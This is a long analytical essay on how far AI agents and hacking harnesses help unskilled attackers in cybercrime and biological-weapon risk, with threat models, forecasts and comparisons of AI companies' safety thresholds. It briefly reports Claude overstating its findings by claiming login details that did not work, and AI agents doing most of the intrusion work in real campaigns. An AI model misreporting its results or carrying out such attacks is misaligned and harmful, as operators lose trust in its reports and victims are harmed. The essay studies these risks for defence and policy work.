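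If careful attackers tend to be more skilled, beginners will be over-represented in these logs, so the logs can't show what share of AI-assisted attacks beginners carry out. The logs may also make beginners look more capable than they usually are, because someone who gives up after one evening leaves no files on a victim's server, and no company reports it. The man who broke into 14 companies may be typical of people with his level of skill, or he may be a rare exception who persisted. Talos's collection is somewhat less skewed toward successes because it includes several failures.

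Records of banned accounts cover only misuse that the company noticed, though they don't depend on attackers exposing their own files. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own products, so it may miss earlier work with another company's model and whatever the attacker did afterwards. It chose the accounts, designed the score and had its own model do some of the grading. It has reasons to exaggerate the problem, since frightening cases make its models look powerful and its investigators vigilant, and reasons to play it down, since it sold the tool. Amazon and Cisco sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry about attackers.

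Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, raise the same concern about incentives and closed data, but their own evidence is independent of the AI companies. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, posted from November 2022 to December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read several thousand closely. They found that criminals were not widely using AI to overcome a lack of skill. In programming, AI mostly helped people who were already skilled, and beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts.

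Most incident reports leave out this comparison with ready-made scripts, although low-skilled criminals have long been able to download or rent tools they can't make. Hughes and colleagues also found that newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge they pick up, and a chatbot is less able to replace that company.

Forum data are also biased, because a beginner whose agent answers every question has less reason to ask one in public. The main sample also ends before the firewall campaign, the 14 break-ins, and the attacks by a hacker who, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), got into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Agents improved quickly over those months, so the forum study is better evidence about beginners using the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023 to 2025 than about those using the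 agents of late 2026.

AI companies could reduce several of these biases with fairly little effort. They could give outside researchers a random sample of the accounts their systems flag, including those whose users achieved nothing, and report how many targets each user tried to attack. The researchers could then grade users' skill from any posts they made on hacking forums before AI agents became available, instead of from sessions in which the model did the work.

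## Attack tools that anyone can download

The man who broke into 14 companies used AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Other attackers use software made for breaking into computers, much of it free. Security testers publish many of the free tools, because a company that wants to find its own weaknesses has to try what an intruder would try. These packages are decades older than AI agents, so there is some record of what people managed to do with them.

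### Ready-made attacks before AI

Hackers were already using the term "script kiddies" in the 1990s for unskilled people who ran attack tools written by others. The best-known package of ready-made attacks is Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. It collects working attack code for many known flaws and lets users run it from one interface. Users don't have to write the code, but they still have to find a vulnerable target, choose an attack that suits it and decide what to do after breaking in.

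Packages like this cover a small part of what a skilled attacker could use. Householder and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, searched public collections of attack code, including Metasploit, for tens of thousands of catalogued flaws. Only about 4% of these flaws had public code within a year. A script kiddie therefore had few attacks to choose from, and an organisation that installed its updates promptly could block most of them.

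Skilled criminals also prefer ready-made attacks, so using somebody else's tool is poor evidence that a person lacks skill. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that a new attack has a large fixed cost, so mass attackers keep using an old one while it still works. Data on some two million attack signatures supported their predictions that mass attackers would tend to use one flaw per version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Sharing an attack reduces the cost per user. If 1,000 people use an attack that cost $50,000 to develop, the development cost is $50 each.

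Attackers may have become faster. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that in the first half of the year, 88% of the exploitation it saw of flaws with public demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so attackers may still ignore most flaws that have such code.

From about 2006, criminals could also rent exploit kits, which attacked the browsers of people who visited a booby-trapped website. Customers still needed visitors and malicious software to install, and they bought both from other criminals. Kits needed constant maintenance, much as XCON did, because browsers kept changing. In 2013, Russian police arrested the developer of Blackhole, the leading kit. The updates stopped, and his customers abandoned it.

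"Booter" services probably required the least from their users. A customer paid a few dollars and typed in a target's address, and the service flooded it with traffic until it went offline. Many customers were teenagers who wanted to knock an opponent out of an online game. They needed no skill to get the full result, because the attack was the same every time, its success was obvious, and someone else ran the equipment.

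*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier and colleagues (2020), looks at the people who ran such machinery. Much of their work was dull and needed little hacking skill, such as keeping servers running, replacing accounts that hosting companies had closed, and answering customers' complaints. Some got bored and quit. Low-skilled people had a place in cybercrime long before AI, but often in support jobs, and customers could keep attacking only as long as these workers were willing to do those jobs.

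### Ransomware as a service

Ransomware developers sell a much more damaging package, which includes the ransomware itself and websites for negotiating, taking payment and threatening to publish stolen data. Their customers, called affiliates, carry out the break-ins and keep most of the ransom. At LockBit, for several years the most active of these gangs, the developers took about 20%.

An affiliate doesn't have to write ransomware, but does have to get into a company's network, find the important machines and persuade the victim to pay. Affiliates can also buy logins from access brokers, who have already broken into the networks, and pay other criminals to launder money. The judgement needed to combine these services is hard to buy. An affiliate has to know, for example, whether a login is worth its price and how much a victim can afford.

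The best figures on how affiliates fared come from Britain's National Crime Agency, which took over LockBit's systems in February 2024. Of the 194 affiliates it identified, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. No more than 80 appeared to have received a ransom, so at least 114, or 59%, had apparently earned nothing, although they had paid thousands to join.

These figures are not success rates for novices, because some affiliates were experienced criminals and some of the 114 may have joined shortly before the police arrived. But they show that a mature package with a support staff left most of its users without the result they wanted. An affiliate who never gets paid may still have shut down a hospital, though, so for security the 119 who got as far as negotiating matter more than the 80.

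In 2022 somebody leaked the program that LockBit used to produce its ransomware, and other groups were soon making their own versions without joining or paying the gang. They did not get LockBit's payment system, its support or its reputation for unlocking files once a victim had paid.

### The seller who could not write ransomware

In August 2025 Anthropic described a person in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. He seemed unable to write or repair the ransomware's essential parts without Claude's help. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) cites him, along with several AI hacking tools, as a sign of how far AI had advanced since 2016.

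If Anthropic judged his skills correctly, AI let him make a product that would normally require a specialist. That is real uplift, though he knew enough to recognise what buyers would want and where to advertise.

His buyers would show the effect of packaging more directly, because they would have received finished software and no help from Claude. Anthropic reported the prices but not what happened to the buyers, so we don't know how many used the software or whether any victim paid. The LockBit figures suggest that most would have earned nothing. The buyers were dealing with an unknown seller who could not fix his own program, and they still had to find a way into a network.

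An AI agent might now do that part for them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that by July 2026, underground markets were selling AI-powered hacking services and AI models altered for criminal use.

### Harnesses built for hacking

With a hacking harness, the user supplies a target and a goal, and the AI model plans and adapts the attack between tools, which Metasploit users had to do themselves.

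The first group known to have run a large campaign this way built its own harness. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group broke into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated its findings, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

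That percentage measures labour rather than skill. People who do only 10 to 20% of the work themselves can run five to ten times as many operations. But the human share here included choosing the targets and approving the important steps, and the same people had built the harness, so the case shows what AI can do for professionals.

Less than a year later, anyone could download something similar. Artex and Cairn are open-source harnesses for security testing, and attackers began using both in the summer of 2026. The table lists the campaigns with the clearest public figures.

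| Campaign | Who used the harness | Targets | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group disclosed by Anthropic, 2025 (own harness) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | A small number |
| Cairn, August–September 2026 | One person or a small team, probably collecting intelligence for China | At least 19 organisations | 10 |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 (Artex) | Chinese state-backed group known since 2021 | More than 200 organisations | About 140 on the widest count, 9 with confirmed activity afterwards |
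| ConnectWise, 2026 (Artex) | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems | No total published |
| South Korean finance, 2026 (Artex) | Unidentified people seeking money | Several institutions | No total published; data on about 67,000 people stolen |

Both counts for Vapor Panda come from CrowdStrike. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike told CyberScoop it had confirmed a compromise, or had moderate confidence of one, at about 70% of the targets. But *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine. The success rate is therefore about 70% if probable break-ins count, and under 5% if success requires confirmed activity after the break-in.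 The group may have had no use for some of the other 131 targets, and may have been saving others for later.

The Cairn figures are better than most because they include the failures. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of them, including a semiconductor company, a standards body and an American teachers' union. That is a high success rate, at about half. Some details come from the harness's own log, which recorded access to more than a million of the union's member records. That number needs independent confirmation, given what Anthropic found about Claude's reports.

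Government warnings are even vaguer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving five such harnesses at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins.

### Speed, cost and noise

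In several attacks, Storm-0940 used Artex to gain privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. CrowdStrike says that a human intruder typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex can exceed 1,500. An agent may waste many of its commands, but this rate still lets a few people attack many organisations at once. The person or small team operating Cairn had attempts under way against 19 organisations within two weeks. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with the month not quite over.

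The cost of computing would stop few people. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning part of Artex alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. This would cost $140 at 10 cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. Some attackers don't pay even that. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal credentials for AI models and then used the stolen accounts to run further attacks.

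John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks, like those these harnesses run, generate a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. But a thief may only need to copy something valuable before anyone reacts. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore advises organisations to automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and to let staff review the decision afterwards.

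Noise should matter more to attackers who need to stay hidden for a long time. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year fails if defenders notice in the first week, while someone who steals customer data may be finished in an afternoon. For a novice, the larger danger is probably being identified afterward, since a noisy attack leaves traces that can help investigators.

None of these campaigns depended on new methods. CISA said the harnesses change the pace of attacks rather than the technique, and Unit 42 found that AI had increased the volume of exploitation but not its complexity. Organisations can therefore still protect themselves by fixing known flaws and securing their logins. However, attackers are now much more likely to probe neglected systems that no human attacker previously had time to examine.

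Attackers can also reach many victims quickly without AI. In November 2026 an unknown group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through a service that all the sites used. Sabin reports no sign so far that AI was involved.

### Who was using them?

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert, which offers little evidence for that claim. Its figure of under three hours seems to come from Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, which is not a group of beginners. Its other main example is the theft from South Korean financial institutions, but nobody has publicly identified the thieves.

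Some security experts make a stronger claim. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian says that even his grandmother could use the tool. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that capability "has been outsourced" and that a would-be hacker now needs only intent. These are opinions about how easy the tool looks, and both men work for companies that sell protection against it. CrowdStrike's written analysis of Vapor Panda is more restrained. It describes a small team pursuing its established mission and reaching more targets than it could by hand.

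The experienced groups also gave their harnesses a lot of help. Vapor Panda's operator steered the agents during intrusions and supplied them with authentication keys. Someone collected inside information about one of Cairn's targets before the attack began. The Cairn attackers also appear to have compared AI models and switched to a stronger one when a target resisted. They had added their own pack of hacking skills, which the public version lacks. That pack is packaged expertise in the narrow sense, but Unit 42 could not say how the operations would have gone without it.

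Even so, the Cairn case contains the best evidence here that novices could get similar results. The attackers often typed little more than the target's domain name and a one-line goal, which anyone could have done. If those operations succeeded about as often as the ones with inside information, the operator's skill added little once the harness was ready. If most of the successes depended on inside information, a novice would have done much worse. Unit 42 has the records to compare the two groups, though 25 operations are too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

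*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, said Artex lets smaller groups run several intrusions at once on a scale they could not manage before. These groups are not necessarily unskilled. One campaign that Amazon studied used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which suggests that the people behind it knew that business well.

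The FBI's notice of 5 December doesn't settle the matter because, as *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes, it identified no attackers. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, drew the opposite lesson from the campaign against 600 firewalls. Its *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* concludes that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. However, that campaign began before Artex appeared, and its attackers had trouble working out what to do when a step failed, a task that newer harnesses take over.

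A search of web data from 1 June to 24 November 2026 found 8,427 Artex control panels open to the internet, which gives a rough idea of how many people have tried Artex. Researchers and legitimate security testers run some of them, and a panel doesn't show how skilled its owner is. But leaving one exposed is careless, so at least some owners are probably not experts. If only 1% of the panels belonged to unskilled attackers, that would be about 84 panels.

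Yet investigators have publicly described few Artex campaigns, and most of those involve experienced groups. Few unskilled owners may attack anyone, or they may try and fail. They may also succeed against small businesses that never find out how the intruder got in. Security companies mostly investigate for large clients and have more reason to publish a report about an attack on a foreign ministry than one on a dentist's office. The small number of known attacks by novices is therefore weak evidence that novices can't use these tools.

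### After the original disappears

Artex's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. Of the 8,427 panels, 7,596 first appeared after that date. The removal did not stop the spread, though it may have slowed it. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, another of the harnesses on CISA's list, after attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies are still accessible.

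Blackhole's customers needed its author because his attacks went out of date. A harness becomes outdated more slowly because much of its ability comes from the model, which the user can replace with a better one. By releasing better models, AI companies unintentionally do much of the maintenance. They can ban accounts that misuse the models they host, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The FBI found that attackers using Artex mostly chose Chinese models, especially the cheaper ones from DeepSeek.

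When the original of an abandoned tool is gone, users have to choose among copies from strangers, which is riskiest for beginners. People have long hidden malware in hacking tools to infect beginners' computers. In January 2025 the security company CloudSEK described a doctored program for making malware, aimed at script kiddies, that had infected more than 18,000 of their devices. The Hacker News reported that by November 2026 there was a copy of Artex with a hidden backdoor. An experienced attacker might inspect the code or test it on a spare machine first, but a novice who doesn't know to do this may give someone else control of his own computer.

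## Forecasts and threat models

The trials measured how often novices finish a task, and the attack records mostly describe people who finished one. A government or an AI company also needs to know how much harm to expect, which depends on how many people would try and how much damage a success would do. Threat models usually estimate this by multiplication:

expected harm = (number of capable and willing people) × (chance that each one tries) × (chance that every step succeeds) × (damage from a success)

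Suppose that 1,000 people are able and willing to commit a crime, that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, that 3% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is 0.3 successes a year, or $3 million. Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the expected harm. AI help mainly raises the chance of success, but it may also lead more people to try by making a project that looked hopeless seem feasible.

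### Why the hardest step matters most

Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance at each of four of them and a 5% chance at the other. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.3%.

A package that raises the success rate of the four easy steps to 99% lifts the overall success rate only to 4.8%, while one that improves only the hard step, to 25%, lifts it to 16.4%. A test that counted improved steps would still score the first package four times as high as the second, even though it is less useful.

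Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask who would most likely be responsible for a biological disaster. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, near zero for the weak and near one for the powerful, with a steep rise in between. In their model, the culprit is probably powerful, because a weak actor's disadvantage at each step multiplies over the whole chain. But as the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

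Suppose a powerful group has a 90% chance of completing each step and a weak group has a 10% chance. The powerful group is then about 59,000 times as likely to complete five steps, but only 81 times as likely to complete two. If there are 1,000 weak groups for every powerful one, the powerful groups together pose about 59 times as much risk when there are five steps, while the weak groups pose about 12 times as much when there are two. An agent that carries out several steps leaves its user fewer to complete, so in this model reliable agents would shift the risk towards people with little skill.

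Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for a new and extremely destructive biological weapon, one step is vastly harder than all the others, and that neither AI nor better biotechnology makes it easier. If he is right, only groups with large resources could succeed, and helping novices with the other steps would add little risk. But his argument is theoretical and concerns new weapons, while worries about novices mostly concern known ones.

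### Retries and shared failures

A person who can keep trying doesn't need a good chance on each attempt. Ten independent tries at 5% succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

In the five-step project, ten tries at the hard step would raise the chance of completing all five steps from 3.3% to 26%. That is a bigger improvement than the one from the package, which raised the chance of success on a single try at the hard step to 25%.

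The calculation fails if the tries are not independent. A 5% success rate could mean that everyone has a 5% chance on each try, or that five people in 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do. In the second case, only five people succeed even if everyone tries ten times. A novice who doesn't understand why an attempt failed may repeat the mistake, while one who learns from it will do better than the formula predicts.

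Steps can also depend on one another. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. This is correct only if each chance is calculated among people who completed the earlier tasks, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

A package also links its users' outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people use the same package, which has a 5% chance of working for everyone and a 95% chance of containing an error that makes them all fail. The expected number of successes is 50, the same as if each person had a separate 5% chance, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, and most likely 0. Repeated failures with one version would then provide little evidence about the next version, which might correct the error.

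Retrying is much quicker and easier in software than in physical work. RAND's agent solved each hacking challenge in under an hour, so ten attempts of that length would take about a working day. If a laboratory procedure takes a month, ten attempts take most of a year, and each one uses up materials. A program usually fails at once, often with an error message, while a mistake in the lab may show up only weeks later, with no sign of its cause.

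Real attackers also risk discovery each time they try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of a discovery that ends the campaign, the chance of succeeding within ten tries is about 27%, compared with 40% if there were no risk of discovery. The risk matters less to someone who can move on to another target, as the firewall attackers did.

### An estimate with real numbers

A laboratory trial measures only one part of the chain of events leading to an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The six parameters of his model cover the number of people, their technical and practical chances of success, their willingness to try, the chance that an attack spreads, and the resulting deaths. He estimates several of these separately for people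 with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

Righetti then considers an AI system that lets an additional 10% of the science and engineering graduates make a known virus and also helps with planning. The table gives his estimates before any safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
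| People who would be capable | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

In Righetti's estimate, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is mainly because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists are, even though he assumes that easier methods would double their willingness. He estimates that well under one person in a million in any group would try each year. Nobody can measure such a rare intention directly, so this is probably one of the weakest parts of the estimate.

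Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is close to Righetti's result. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had read his analysis first. He also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models.

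Righetti's range for the AI scenario is wide enough to include an estimate one-fifth of his own. The model is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for predicting deaths. Two people who accept the trial results may still give estimates of willingness that differ tenfold, and further laboratory trials would not settle that disagreement.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial by Hong and colleagues before the results were known. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

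| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were nearly right about novices with only the internet, but they wrongly expected AI to double the success rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the error, even in a small trial. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, the probability of seeing only four successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%.

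The virologists instead greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI, although they knew the work best. Perhaps, like the Russian weapons scientist whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that knowledge of virology makes people worse at such forecasts.

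The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change is small for such a surprising result, but "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices.

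The forecasters expected a larger effect to raise the risk more. If a repeat trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%, roughly double the 0.3% baseline, even though novices' success rate would be five times higher. If harm were proportional to that success rate, people like the novices would account for about a third of the baseline risk, and accidents, experts and governments for the rest. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers fit the view that novices account for only part of the risk.

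After the trial, they expected 7% of a group using AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice.

### A benchmark reached years early

The forecasts in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey erred in the opposite direction. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. Most participants thought no model would match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

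People had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a test and overestimated how much the same generation of models would help a novice in the lab. Both errors matter because the experts had treated the test as a sign of danger. When the institute questioned its 77 forecasters later in 2025, after a model had reached that level, their median risk estimate was still 0.3% rather than 1.5%. Some of the people and the exact question were different, and the later group may have counted on safeguards. Still, experts' predictions of how they would respond to a result seem to be a poor guide to what forecasters believe after it happens.

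### How AI companies define dangerous help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model crosses one, the company is supposed to add safeguards. The table compares how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treat biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its framework remained the foundation of its approach.

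| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to less capable people | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Help to experts | Replaces rare specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without recruiting one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | No separate threshold |
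| Stated comparison | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | For novices, the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Main evidence | Written arguments in regular risk reports, with no decisive tests fixed in advance | Automated tests with preset warning levels, then deeper studies if needed | Early-warning tests and alert levels, with expert judgement |

Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead of their skill. It would therefore count Aum Shinrikyo as well resourced despite the group's limited biological skill, and count a doctoral student without money as poorly resourced, even though the student may have the skill. Its threshold also depends on expected harm, and so on every step leading to that harm, including how many people would try to cause it. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds mostly by what a model enables a person to do. A company could therefore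 find that a model helps novices considerably and still conclude that it is below a threshold like Google DeepMind's, because few novices would use the help.

None of the three policies specifies what share of less skilled people must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the roughly 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that would be 2,000 people or all 20 million. Righetti's threshold of an additional 10% is much clearer, and a trial could test it.

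The policies treat hacking differently. OpenAI's lower threshold is met if a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's is met if a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm. Neither definition includes the user's skill, and Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for hacking. Leaving out the user's skill makes sense if an agent does nearly all the work, as in RAND's retest, but such a threshold doesn't separate tools that only experts can control from tools that anybody can use.

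### What counts as evidence

OpenAI runs automated tests first because they are quick enough to use on every important release. If the results are worrying, its internal advisory group can ask for a closer study, which may include laboratory work. The preset warning levels make it harder to explain away a bad result, although the final decision still requires judgement. Google DeepMind sets alert levels that should give a warning before a model reaches the threshold, and tries to test models with the kinds of harness that people are likely to build for them.

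Anthropic's policy relies on arguments instead, because the company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company use new kinds of evidence, such as the September exercise with teams of biologists. But it also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

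No company claims to know precisely how large the risk is. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind says it builds its scenarios from published research, past cases, expert surveys and the advice of its own specialists. It says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little data. It uses these estimates mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reached different conclusions about their own models, perhaps partly because they define their thresholds differently. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), a Google DeepMind vice president said in July that the company's models had not reached its critical biological threshold. Anthropic treats its leading model as having crossed its own novice threshold, as a precaution. Anthropic's model might also be more capable, or the companies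 might require different amounts of proof.

All three policies also leave some room for comparisons with competitors. Google DeepMind says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already available. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore measure a model's ability against a fixed baseline, but the "boiling frog" problem can return when they decide how to respond to the results.

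### Acting before the evidence arrives

In his METR essay, Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for dangerous biological questions probably took months to develop, and a company that waits for a bad result will have to rush the work or delay its model. Using filters early also gives engineers time to reduce how many legitimate scientific questions they block.

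Another problem with trials is that models improve faster than researchers can test them on people. Even an unchanged model can become more useful after its release, as users learn to ask better questions and other developers build tools around it or add written procedures like those in SkillsBench. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of tests as a lower limit on what people may eventually achieve with a model.

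The case against acting on benchmarks is that they have already raised one false alarm, about how much the models of 2025 would help novices in the laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had warned that research on the subject was new, often speculative and limited in its methods. It argued that a confident answer needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Restrictions can also do harm, since a filter that stops a novice from making a weapon may stop a biologist from studying a disease.

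Righetti agrees that the trial implies a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The trial is also evidence against relying on the accuracy of models' answers, as Brent and McKelvey do. The sceptics have the better evidence for the models of mid-2025, but they can't assume it holds for the models of late 2026, because nobody has published a comparable trial of those.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to act on a small probability. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has the abilities in Righetti's scenario. By his central estimate, those abilities would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year without safeguards, so releasing the model without them while waiting a year for a trial would cause 1,200 expected deaths. If the company thinks the chance is 0.1%, the figure is 12. Safeguards would have to obstruct a great deal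 of useful research to do more harm than 1,200 deaths, but perhaps not to do more than 12. Righetti's ranges are too wide for this calculation to settle whether safeguards are justified, but it shows that a person can distrust benchmarks and still reasonably want safeguards.

The case for precaution is stronger when a company can't reverse its decision to release a model. Righetti would use cheaper tests for models released between his six-monthly trials. If a trial later reveals a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

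Experts in the earlier survey thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large epidemic was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, if developers also kept their best models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical world rather than measurements. Because DNA companies do the screening, it can still work when an AI company's own safeguards fail.

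Waiting for evidence is less risky in hacking, where researchers can test an agent within days and victims can usually repair the damage. Some evidence also exists already, since people with little skill have broken into companies. Deciding what to do about the most capable models is harder. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its models had reached its highest threshold for hacking, which covers attacks on well-defended systems without human help. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the highest level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so whether the work stops may depend on whether being unable to rule out that level counts as reaching it.
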